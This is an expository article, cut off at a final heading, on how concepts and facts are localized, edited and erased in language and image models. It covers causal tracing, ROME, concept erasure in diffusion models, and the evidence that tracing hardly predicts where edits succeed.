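# What it means for a concept to be localized in a neural network, judged by what erasing it damages and what can be recovered

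## How concepts are erased from and edited in neural networks

Neural networks trained on very large collections of text and images learn some things their owners don't want them to produce, such as a living artist's style, a private person's details, an outdated fact, or instructions for making a weapon. Training a new model on cleaned data is expensive and works imperfectly. Training version 2.0 of the image generator Stable Diffusion on data filtered to remove explicit images took 150,000 hours of processor time. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) tested it on a standard set of 4,703 risky prompts, and it still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

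Researchers have looked for ways to change a model after it has been trained. Concept erasure changes a model's internal numbers so that it no longer expresses or encodes a chosen concept. Knowledge editing makes a model give a new answer for a chosen fact, and unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. "Concept" here loosely means anything the model has learned that an experimenter tries to remove, such as a kind of object, a fact or a behaviour. In practice, a set of test prompts determines what counts as part of the concept.

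*MACE* (2024) presents a method for erasing many concepts at once from an image generator, and its tests include making the generator unable to draw a horse. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) has as its standard illustration an edit that makes a language model place the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle, in Paris. The purpose of this edit is to learn about the network. If a small change in one part of the network makes the model give the new location, the change seems to reveal where the network stored the fact.

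### Weights, activations and layers

A network's weights are numbers that are learned during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input. The network computes them in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before.

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long vector of activations for each token, which every layer updates. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

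$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the vector after attention has made its contribution. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP block (for multi-layer perceptron, also known as the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. Since each component only adds to a running sum, an experimenter can replace one component's contribution and watch what happens to the output.

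Many researchers take the MLP blocks to be the place where facts sit. The idea goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, who wrote the block as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = f(x K^\top)\,V.$$

Each row of $K$ is a key, which the layer compares with the incoming vector $x$ to produce a score. The function $f$ typically sets negative scores to zero, and each remaining score scales the corresponding row of $V$, called a value. The output is the sum of the scaled values. To see what the keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and had graduate students look for patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every key, such as phrases that end with "base" in the military sense or passages about television shows.

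They also found an average of 3.6 patterns per key, so a key does not generally correspond to a single pattern. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, which means the layer's output usually combined hundreds of values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value in it.

Superposition may make the crowding worse. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. For example, one neuron may respond to city names, date formats and programming terms (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two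 dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. This causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too.

In the pentagon, erasing one feature also damages the other four. The directions lie 72 degrees apart, so deleting everything along one of them leaves the two features beside it with 95% of their length and the two across from it with 59%, and puts all four on a single line. Overlaps can be much smaller in large models, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. It is also still uncertain how much superposition large language models contain. Barez and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis, since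 neurons with several unrelated meanings can arise even in networks with more neurons than necessary.

### From a prompt to a picture

A text-to-image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until a picture remains. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, which denoises a compressed version of the image and then uses a decoder to turn it into pixels. A text encoder network converts the prompt into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoiser use these vectors to influence the image by computing $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$. The queries $Q$ come from the partly denoised image, the keys $K$ and values $V$ come from the text (they are unrelated to the keys and values of an MLP block), and $d$ is a scaling constant. Each region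 of the image therefore draws most on the words it matches best. The word "horse" influences the image through cross-attention, but the look of a horse need not depend on it. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which had "car" in its prompt. The contribution of cross-attention depended on whether the prompt included the word, while self-attention, which relates regions of the image to one another, helped form the car in both pictures.

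### Three kinds of intervention

**Removing a direction from activations** does not change the model's weights. If a concept corresponds to a unit vector $\phi$, then $\phi^\top h$ measures how strongly the concept is present in an activation vector $h$. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces $h$ with $h - (\phi^\top h)\,\phi$, which has no component along $\phi$. This removes the concept only if the model doesn't represent it anywhere else. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal, where a single direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other structures that affect refusal may remain unidentified.

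**Editing weights to change one fact** is the business of ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method of Meng and colleagues. They chose the site by causal tracing, which garbles the subject's name and looks for the internal states that bring back the right answer when restored. They then treated $W$, the second weight matrix of one MLP block, as a memory that returns a value $v$ when multiplied by a key $k$, and wrote a new entry into it. For the Space Needle it goes like this:

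1. Feed the model short random texts that end in "Space Needle", read the activations inside the MLP block at the last token of the name, and average them. The average is the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an output vector of the block that makes the model complete the prompt with "Paris", with a penalty if the model's completions of "Space Needle is a" drift. The result is the value $v_*$.
3. Replace $W$ with

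$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

The matrix $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$, the value that encodes the new fact. For any other key $k$, the output shifts by $\Lambda$ times $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$, which measures how much $k$ overlaps with the Space Needle's key, so the edit leaves the output unchanged only for keys with no overlap. The edit is called "rank-one" because the added matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row (*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, 2025).

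Most later methods of this family still change the second matrix, usually in early MLP blocks, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026). *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) lists other methods that keep edits in an external store or train a second network to predict the weight changes.

Image generators have a close relative of ROME in UCE (Unified Concept Editing), which rewrites the cross-attention matrices that turn text vectors into keys and values. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *Empty SPACE*, give its objective as

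$$\min_W \sum_{i} \lVert W c_i - W^o c_i^* \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_{j} \lVert W c_j - W^o c_j \rVert^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert W - W^o \rVert^2.$$

Here $W^o$ is the original matrix, $c_i$ is the text vector for "horse", $c_i^*$ is the vector for a substitute such as "animal", and the $c_j$ are the vectors for concepts to protect. After the edit, the matrix maps "horse" to roughly the output it used to produce for "animal". An explicit formula gives the best $W$, so the method needs no training.

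**Unlearning by training** continues the model's training with a new objective, often without singling out a site beforehand.

- *Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse on the text to forget, making that text ever less probable. Nothing tells it to stop, and the model's other abilities can collapse.
- *NPO*, from *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024), adapts a way of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers by supplying only rejected ones. Its loss, $-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\bigl(-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}}\bigr)$ averaged over the forget set, has a floor, so the pressure fades once the unwanted answer's probability $P_\theta$ is far below the original model's $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ ($\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant).
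- *RMU* (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles the activations that dangerous text produces at a chosen layer and holds those for ordinary text steady. It comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), along with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and computer security.
- *ESD* (Erased Stable Diffusion), from Gandikota and colleagues, trains an image model's noise prediction for the prompt "horse" to match $\epsilon^*(x_t,t) - \eta\,\bigl(\epsilon^*(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon^*(x_t,t)\bigr)$. The frozen original model supplies the predictions $\epsilon^*$ with and without the prompt $c$; their difference is what the word "horse" adds, and the training target subtracts it with strength $\eta$.

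ESD has two versions. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention weights, and Gandikota and colleagues recommend it for erasing artists' styles, which depend on the name in the prompt. ESD-u trains the denoiser's other weights and suits erasing nudity or whole classes of objects, since it acts whether or not the prompt names them. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still uses both ESD and UCE as comparison methods.

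### Testing an edit

The edited model should answer "Paris" to the prompt used for the edit (efficacy) and when the question is reworded (generalization, or paraphrase). The rest of its knowledge should not change, so it should still place other Seattle landmarks in Seattle (specificity, or neighbourhood). Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false facts, to measure all three, and used it to test edits to GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. The table gives percentages of cases. "Constrained" fine-tuning limits how far any weight may move.

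| Method | New answer beats old, edited prompt | New answer beats old, paraphrases | Old answer still wins, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

The three methods perform almost identically on the edited prompt alone, but plain fine-tuning also changed many neighbouring facts, and in half the cases constrained fine-tuning changed little beyond the response to one wording. The measured damage also depends heavily on which other facts the test samples. On an older benchmark that checks a randomly chosen unrelated fact, the same plain fine-tuning lowered GPT-2 XL's score by only one percentage point, from 24.2 to 23.2. A specificity score based on unrelated facts is therefore weak evidence that an edit was precise.

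Image models are tested in a similar way. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) scores the erased concept, its paraphrases, and related concepts that should be unaffected. Erasing a concept often damages related ones. For "horse", an obvious related concept is "zebra", which *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) includes among its test objects. Novello and Tonello add robustness as a criterion, meaning that prompts designed to bring the concept back should fail.

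### From a successful edit to a location

Tracing, editing and testing together invite an argument:

1. Researchers traced a concept to a site in the network.
2. They changed that site.
3. The concept disappeared from the model's answers, or a new fact took its place.
4. Therefore the concept was located at that site.

Meng and colleagues tried ROME at many combinations of layer and token. It worked best in middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, roughly where tracing had located the facts. From this they concluded that they understood both where and how the model stores facts. Comparing sites is much better evidence than one successful edit, but their comparison rests on averages over many facts, and the trace for a single fact can vary with its wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Space Needle's city to layer 18 for one wording and layer 14 for another.

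Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, object to the move from step 3 to step 4. A successful edit at the traced site does not show that the site was necessary, or that the same edit would have failed elsewhere. If a memory sums contributions from many layers, a strong enough change at any of several points could produce the wrong answer, even at points that contributed little to the right answer.

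In step 3, "disappeared" means only that the model no longer produces the concept in response to the test prompts. If an experimenter erases "horse" through cross-attention alone, the word may lose its effect while the weights that shape a horse's body stay unchanged, and a little further training might reconnect the word to those weights. A wide effect is also ambiguous. If zebras vanish along with horses, the site may have held something broader than "horse", perhaps the build of a four-legged grazing animal, or two separate concepts whose directions overlap.

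## Three meanings of "localized"

Calling a concept "localized" at a site can mean that the site carries information about the concept, that the model's answers depend on the site, or that changing the site's weights is enough to change the concept. Much of the disagreement over whether networks keep knowledge in one place or spread it out comes from treating evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another.

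Let $K$ be the concept and $B_K$ the model's average score on a set of test prompts about $K$, for example how often the model places the Space Needle in Seattle. Let $S$ be a set of at most $k$ units, where a unit can be a neuron, a layer, a direction in activation space or anything else the experimenter picks.

- **Representational localization** holds if a simple readout can recover $K$ from the activations of $S$ alone. The readout is usually a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the concept from activations and must then do so on new examples. High accuracy shows that the information is available in $S$. To show that it is mainly in $S$, the experimenter also needs other sets of $k$ units, or everything outside $S$, to do clearly worse with the same kind of probe.
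- **Causal localization** holds if intervening on $S$ changes $B_K$ in a predicted way while the model otherwise keeps working. If deleting $S$ makes $B_K$ fall, that is evidence that $S$ is necessary. If restoring $S$ in a run with a garbled prompt makes $B_K$ recover, as in causal tracing, that is evidence that $S$ is sufficient. A site can pass either test and fail the other.
- **Editable localization** holds if some change to the weights, confined to a small region, gives the model a new answer that survives rewording and leaves other facts alone. To claim that a particular region is the right one, the experimenter must also show that the same method does worse on other regions with the same budget.

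### What a claim has to specify

Before we can test the claim that "facts are localized in the middle MLP blocks", we have to specify which facts, the test prompts, the unit, how many units are allowed, and the measuring procedure. Changing any of these can change the answer.

The prompts matter because different wordings of the same fact can point to different neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) tested erasure on such facts in GPT-2. Erasing the neurons found with a single wording gave an erasure score of only 0.09 out of 1 on reworded questions. Erasing the neurons found with any of the wordings raised this to 0.60, but the score for leaving other facts intact fell from 0.97 to 0.70. A location found with one prompt may therefore only be where the model responds to that prompt.

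The budget matters because localization is a matter of degree. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) withheld artists' names from the blocks that used them most in PixArt-α, an image generator. Withholding a name from 4 of the 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style typically took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about twelve. Van Gogh's style therefore counts as distributed with a budget of four blocks but localized with a budget of twelve, which is 43% of the model's blocks.

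A budget must also specify what is counted, because that determines whether an edit is small. ROME's edit to GPT-2 XL changes one matrix. The change can be described with 8,000 numbers, but it generally alters all of the matrix's entries, of which there are about 10 million.

### A probe can read what the model ignores

Suppose a network computes two copies, $a$ and $b$, of the signal "this prompt is about a horse", and only $a$ feeds into the output. A probe can read the concept perfectly from $b$, but deleting $b$ doesn't change the output. By the definition above, $b$ is a site of representational localization, though this doesn't mean the model uses it.

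The remedy is to follow the probe with an intervention, as Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) did in *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*. They studied choices that the prompt leaves to the image generator, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person". They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, labeled them with a separate classifier, and trained probes to predict the label from each layer's activations. Probes did better after self-attention layers than after cross-attention layers, which is plausible because no word in the prompt specifies the gender.

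They then pushed activations along the probes' directions to bring the mix of men and women closer to a target. The distance from the target was 0.564 in the original model. It fell to 0.085 when they intervened after self-attention and to 0.365 when they intervened after cross-attention in the same blocks, which agreed with the probe results. But the layers where a choice was easiest to read and steer were not reliably the best ones to fine-tune. For age, fine-tuning self-attention raised the distance from 0.752 to 0.770, while fine-tuning cross-attention lowered it to 0.681. Cross-attention was also the better place to fine-tune for race.

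Even "gender" was an imprecise target. Probes could partly distinguish images in which the model chose the person's gender by default from images whose prompt specified it. Their accuracy was 62% for men and 71% for women, compared with 50% for guessing. Sites found by inserting a word into the prompt may therefore be the wrong ones for a choice the model makes by default.

### Other components can cover for a missing one

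Deleting a component (ablation) is the usual test of whether it is necessary, but it can underestimate the component's contribution. Suppose a component adds 3 points of evidence for the right answer and later components add 1. If the later components add 3 after the deletion, the total falls only from 4 to 3, so ablation measures a contribution of 1 point instead of 3.

Something like this happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer in a model recalling facts, another layer compensated. This was surprising because it occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so rewards redundancy.

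A network can compensate for an ablation without holding a second copy of the knowledge. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examines GPT-2 Small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, called Name Movers, copy the right name to the output. The researchers ablated these heads and compared each later head's contribution before and after. Two heads that normally suppress a name copied by earlier heads accounted for 39% of the recovery. With the Name Movers gone, there was less copying to suppress, so these two heads stopped suppressing the answer. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar effect, in which late MLP layers lower the score of the most likely word.

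There is no fixed correction for this. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) documents self-repair across model families and sizes, but the repair is incomplete, varies from prompt to prompt and sometimes overshoots. A large drop after an ablation is still good evidence that the component mattered, provided the rest of the model still works, but a small drop is weak evidence that it didn't. Experimenters can also measure what the component was adding to the running sum before the ablation, and should report that alongside the drop.

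### An edit can work at a site that never held the concept

*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually clear case of an edit that blocks a concept on its way to the output. Recent image generators have a narrow layer between the text encoder and the much larger network that generates the image. Kumar and colleagues replaced this layer with a transcoder, a small network trained to reproduce the layer's output using many features, only a few of which are active at once. They then disabled the features linked to a style or object. The method worked on the diffusion models Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, and also on Infinity, which generates images by a different process. On Flux, it removed styles up to 21 percentage points more accurately than competing methods.

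Every prompt has to pass through this layer, and the network after it keeps all its weights, so we shouldn't conclude that the layer had stored Van Gogh's brushwork. The method still meets the criterion for editable localization, because it changes a small region, removes the concept and largely preserves the others. Editable localization is about where one can control a concept. The next section examines the evidence on whether tracing helps to find good places to edit.

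### Neurons, directions and features

The earliest claims of this kind about facts in transformers used single neurons as the unit. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for neurons in the MLP blocks of BERT, an early language model, that were responsible for particular facts. They scored neuron $i$, whose normal activation is $\bar w_i$, by

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha,$$

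where $P$ is the probability of the right answer. In other words, they raised the neuron's activation gradually from zero to its normal value and added up how much the answer responded. Suppressing or amplifying the high-scoring neurons changed the model's predictions, and in a few case studies they updated or deleted a fact by altering those neurons.

Niu and colleagues re-examined this claim in 2024 on BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-2. They found that the same procedure also picks out neurons for grammatical patterns, and that changing the chosen neurons usually shifts the answer's probability without changing which answer the model ranks first. The grammar result is more an objection to the name "knowledge neuron" than to localization, since a grammatical pattern could be localized too. The weak effect is a more serious problem for localization, because if the model can still produce a fact without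 its supposed neurons, those neurons store at most part of it.

The neuron may be the wrong unit for judging whether a concept is localized, because a concept can be spread over many neurons but confined to one direction. Suppose a concept lies along a direction with equal weight on each of 100 neurons. Zeroing ten of those neurons lowers the concept's signal by only 10% and also disturbs every other concept that uses them. Removing the direction deletes the signal completely.

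In practice, such directions are hard to find. A sparse autoencoder is meant to learn them by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary of directions. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared features with neurons in two sizes of the language model Gemma 2. They set features or neurons to zero and measured the relative fall in the probability of the right answer to factual questions. In the smaller model, the fall was 85% for features taken from the running sum after each MLP block and 45% for neurons. Zeroing one such feature lowered the probability by about 60%, roughly three times as much as zeroing one neuron.

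This comparison somewhat favors the features, because a feature of the running sum can include what every earlier layer has added along that direction, whereas a neuron belongs to a single block. Features taken from inside the MLP blocks are a fairer match for neurons, and they produced a fall of 73%, so the advantage is smaller but still large. A limit of one feature is also looser than a limit of one neuron, because a single feature can involve thousands of neurons.

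Erasing a concept can have a strong effect without being selective. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) identified the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. All four groups shared about 38% of the model's own neurons and about 18% of the features in a dictionary of 16,000, so the features overlapped less, but still considerably. To measure selectivity, the researchers suppressed one concept and subtracted the average damage to the others from the damage to the target. When they set the relevant units to zero, features were more selective than neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons. Features did better in 38 of 40 with a gentler method, which replaces an activation $x$ with $(1-\pi(x))\,x$, where $\pi(x)$ is the estimated probability that the target concept produced it. Features seem to help most when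 the suppression method also accounts for their remaining overlap.

A deeper objection is that a learned dictionary is only one of many possible dictionaries. Chen and colleagues trained dictionaries of four sizes and saw features split into finer ones as the dictionary grew, so the number of features a fact occupies depends partly on the size the experimenter chose. Korznikov and colleagues found that random baselines with suitable constraints can match trained autoencoders on several tests of interpretability, probing and editing. Chen and colleagues' random directions did badly, with a fall of only 5%, so the comparison depends heavily on how the baseline is built. Anyone who claims that a concept is "one feature" should name the dictionary, and the claim is more convincing if a second, separately trained dictionary gives the same result.

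### Image generators

In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) adapted causal tracing to Stable Diffusion. They restored one layer at a time and scored how well the image matched its caption. In the denoiser, a type of network called a UNet, restoring any one of many layers could bring an attribute back, and these layers differed between attributes. The first self-attention layer mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. Cross-attention layers mostly seemed unimportant. In the text encoder, the only site that stood out was the first self-attention layer at the last token of the subject's name.

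This result held only for some models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found the same single site in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but no such site in SD-XL or DeepFloyd, which use other text encoders. So they instead gave a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a neutral prompt, such as "a painting", and the remaining layers the original prompt naming Van Gogh. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers starting at the eighth controlled style, and two starting at the sixth controlled objects and facts.

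On the same model, tracing made cross-attention look unimportant, while swapping prompts made it look decisive. Both results can be correct. Tracing tests whether one clean layer is enough to bring back Van Gogh's style while the other layers still work from a garbled prompt. Swapping tests whether the style survives when a few layers no longer receive his name. If those layers only produce the style together, restoring one of them would not bring it back, but withholding the name from all of them would remove it.

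Swapping prompts generalized to other models better than tracing did. In SD-XL, three of the 70 cross-attention layers could control style and five others could control objects. OpenJourney, which has the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but further training on other images, had its control sites in the same places, which suggests that their location depends more on the architecture than on the training data. DeepFloyd was an exception because it had no general site for facts. Layers starting at the sixth controlled the face of "the British Monarch", and layers starting at the twelfth controlled "the President of the United States". Editing the weights at these sites also worked poorly. Basu and colleagues attribute this to the text encoder, which spreads information about the subject over later tokens that their edit didn't change.

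Newer diffusion models replace the UNet with a stack of transformer blocks, and some have no separate cross-attention layers. Zarei and colleagues therefore ranked whole blocks, using the size of the vector that a concept's words add to the image through attention:

$$\mathrm{cont}_{i,j} = \Bigl\lVert \sum_{h} \mathrm{attn}^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \Bigr\rVert_2 .$$

Here $i$ is a position in the image, $j$ a word token and $h$ an attention head. They confirmed the ranking by giving the top blocks a neutral prompt. The method worked on three models. Concepts were concentrated in a small set of SANA's 10 blocks and more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, which has 57 blocks, copyrighted characters, places and celebrities disappeared more readily than animals, so "horse" is probably harder to remove there than "Batman".

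The attention score is convenient but does not always identify the best site. With a budget of six blocks in PixArt-α, the best run of consecutive blocks, found by trying them all, lowered the similarity to the artist's style by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the blocks chosen by the score.

Visual autoregressive models, such as Infinity, predict a coarse version of the image and then add detail at finer and finer scales, rather than removing noise. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that ranking layers alone worked poorly for these models, so they used combinations of layer, scale and position in the image instead. Otherwise, their procedure is close to that of Zarei and colleagues. They choose sites using an attention score, then supply a neutral prompt at those sites. About 95% of the signal they intercepted was in the first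 two scales, before the image has any fine detail.

They also ran the controls needed to support a causal claim. Intervening on the top 5% of sites in Infinity lowered the match between image and target concept from 0.284 to 0.185 and barely changed the match with the background. Intervening on the bottom 5% had almost no effect, and intervening on a random 5% slightly weakened the concept and damaged the background. The table shows the results of fine-tuning Infinity to erase nudity with different budgets. The last column gives the distance between generated images and real photographs, so lower is better.

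| Sites trained | Nudity detections | Distance from real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 211 | 29.32 |
| Top 1% | 118 | 29.42 |
| Top 3% | 88 | 29.68 |
| Top 5% | 75 | 29.90 |
| Top 10% | 59 | 32.14 |
| Whole model | 82 | 30.14 |

There is no point at which the concept is gone and everything else is untouched. Jiang and colleagues chose 5% as the best compromise but acknowledge that the right figure may differ between concepts. Also, 5% of the sites is not the same as 5% of the weights, since a transformer applies the same weights at every position.

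The top 5% of sites for a concept were stable, overlapping by about 84% between prompts and about 90% between random starting points. The overlap between different concepts was only about 4%, but the concepts tested were Van Gogh's style, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower, which have little in common. The low overlap is therefore very little evidence that closely related concepts, such as horses and donkeys, have separate sites, and Jiang and colleagues expect such concepts to share them.

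## Whether knowing where knowledge sits helps to change or remove it

Finding where a network stores a fact may not help to change it, because the search may point to the wrong place, or because the right place may be no better for editing than many others. To tell these two problems apart, some researchers have trained knowledge into weights they chose, so that they knew its location in advance.

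### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to choose the layer for ROME, measures how much of the right answer each internal state can bring back. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it goes like this:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save the output of every MLP block at every token. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, the probability of "Seattle" in this run is 0.923.
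2. Run the model again, but add random noise to the vectors that represent the words "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer, replace the output with the one saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers, and repeat for every combination of token and layer.

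The score for token $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{Tracing effect} = p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{(t,\ell)}) - p(o_{\text{true}} \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r),$$

where $s_{\text{noise}}$ is the garbled subject, $r$ is the relation ("is in the city of"), $o_{\text{true}}$ is the right answer and $v_{(t,\ell)}$ is the saved output. A high score means that this output carries enough information to bring the answer back.

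Restoring one layer often has little effect, so experimenters usually restore a window of neighbouring layers at once. Meng and colleagues used ten, and Hase and colleagues mostly used five. A wide window makes the location less precise and distorts the scores near the first and last layers. With a window of ten, layer 5's score comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, but layer 1's comes from restoring only layers 1 to 5. Layer 5 therefore tends to look more important than layer 1, even if it matters no more.

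### Tracing hardly predicts where an edit will work

Meng and colleagues compared tracing with editing using averages over many facts, while Hase and colleagues compared them fact by fact, using 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, usually edit GPT-J somewhere in layers 4 to 9. Many of the facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, such as in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If location matters, an edit at layer 6 should work better on facts with a strong trace at layer 6.

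They measured success mainly by the rewrite score, which is the gain in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

$$\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}}) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}})}.$$

At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with strong traces there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

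They also tested how well an edit's success could be predicted from the layer edited, the tracing effect at that layer, or both. The table shows the percentage of variance in the rewrite score that each explains.

| Task | Editing method | Layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 94.7 | 1.6 | 94.8 |
| Insert a false answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 77.5 | 5.5 | 77.7 |
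| Erase the true answer | ROME | 85.7 | 1.9 | 85.8 |
| Erase the true answer | MEMIT | 92.5 | 1.9 | 92.5 |
| Erase the true answer | Fine-tuning five layers | 69.8 | 2.5 | 70.0 |
| Force the true answer despite noise | Fine-tuning five layers | 63.4 | 10.0 | 66.6 |

For ROME, the choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and tracing adds 0.1 percentage points. Most of this variance probably comes from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, since ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. The choice among those other layers therefore made little difference, which left little variation in success for tracing to predict. Scores on reworded prompts were less uniform. The layer explained 27.9% of their variance, and tracing added 2.4 points, which is more but still small.

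The result was similar in GPT-2 XL, on a second set of questions, and with a location method that sets internal states to zero instead of restoring them. It also held for the 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. Location should matter most for these facts, but tracing added only 0.2 points.

Inserting a false answer is arguably the wrong test, since a new answer can override an old one without changing it. Erasure should depend more on where the old answer sits. Hase and colleagues tested erasure by editing GPT-J to make the true answer less likely, using the 489 facts to which the model assigned a probability of at least 2%. Tracing added at most 0.3 points with any of four editing methods.

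Tracing helped most, by up to 3.2 points, in a task designed to resemble it. In that task, the subject's name was again noisy, and the edit had to make the model give the right answer anyway. The task has little practical use, and even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the traces.

Causal tracing measures where the model carries information while processing a prompt, not where changing the weights would work best. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the method is wrong, and they credit it with showing that the last token of the subject's name is important.

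### How an edit can work away from the fact

ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little of the fact. To explain this, Hase and colleagues hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit at one layer could then override what the others contribute. One difficulty they point out is that rearranging a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer at which the information enters should matter.

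Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, found a mechanism that could explain the overriding. They trained a single mask, which sets a fixed pattern of weights to zero, to undo 3,000 ROME edits, then tested it on 1,700 edits to other facts with the same ten kinds of relation. If every edit worked through its own set of weights, the mask could not undo edits it had not been trained on.

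A mask that set the same 10% of the edited matrix to zero made GPT-2 XL prefer the original answer again in 82% of the test cases. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask's training did not include these facts, so it could not have supplied the answers. The model must still have had the original knowledge, either in other layers or in the part of the matrix that the mask left unchanged.

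Holmov and colleagues traced the effect to attention. The edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the running sum, and later attention layers give it so much weight that the original fact no longer reaches the output. In GPT-2 XL, ROME's false answers had an average probability of 0.87 after the edit, whereas the true answers had averaged only 0.045 before it. When the researchers applied the mask before editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests the edits depend on this mechanism. The rise in probability was much less consistent in Llama 3.2, with an effect size of 0.34 compared with 3.78 in GPT-2 XL, so the mechanism may be weaker there.

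Behaviours raise the same problem. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied a method that makes a language model more truthful by shifting the activations of selected attention heads. With the method's standard shift, the selected heads looked very different from 16 random heads, which seemed to be evidence that truthfulness was localized in them. When Wang and Veitch instead searched for the best possible shift at each set of heads, the random heads often worked as well as the selected ones. A site may therefore look special in a comparison with random sites only because the experimenter hasn't found a good way to edit the others.

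### Looking up a fact and extracting it

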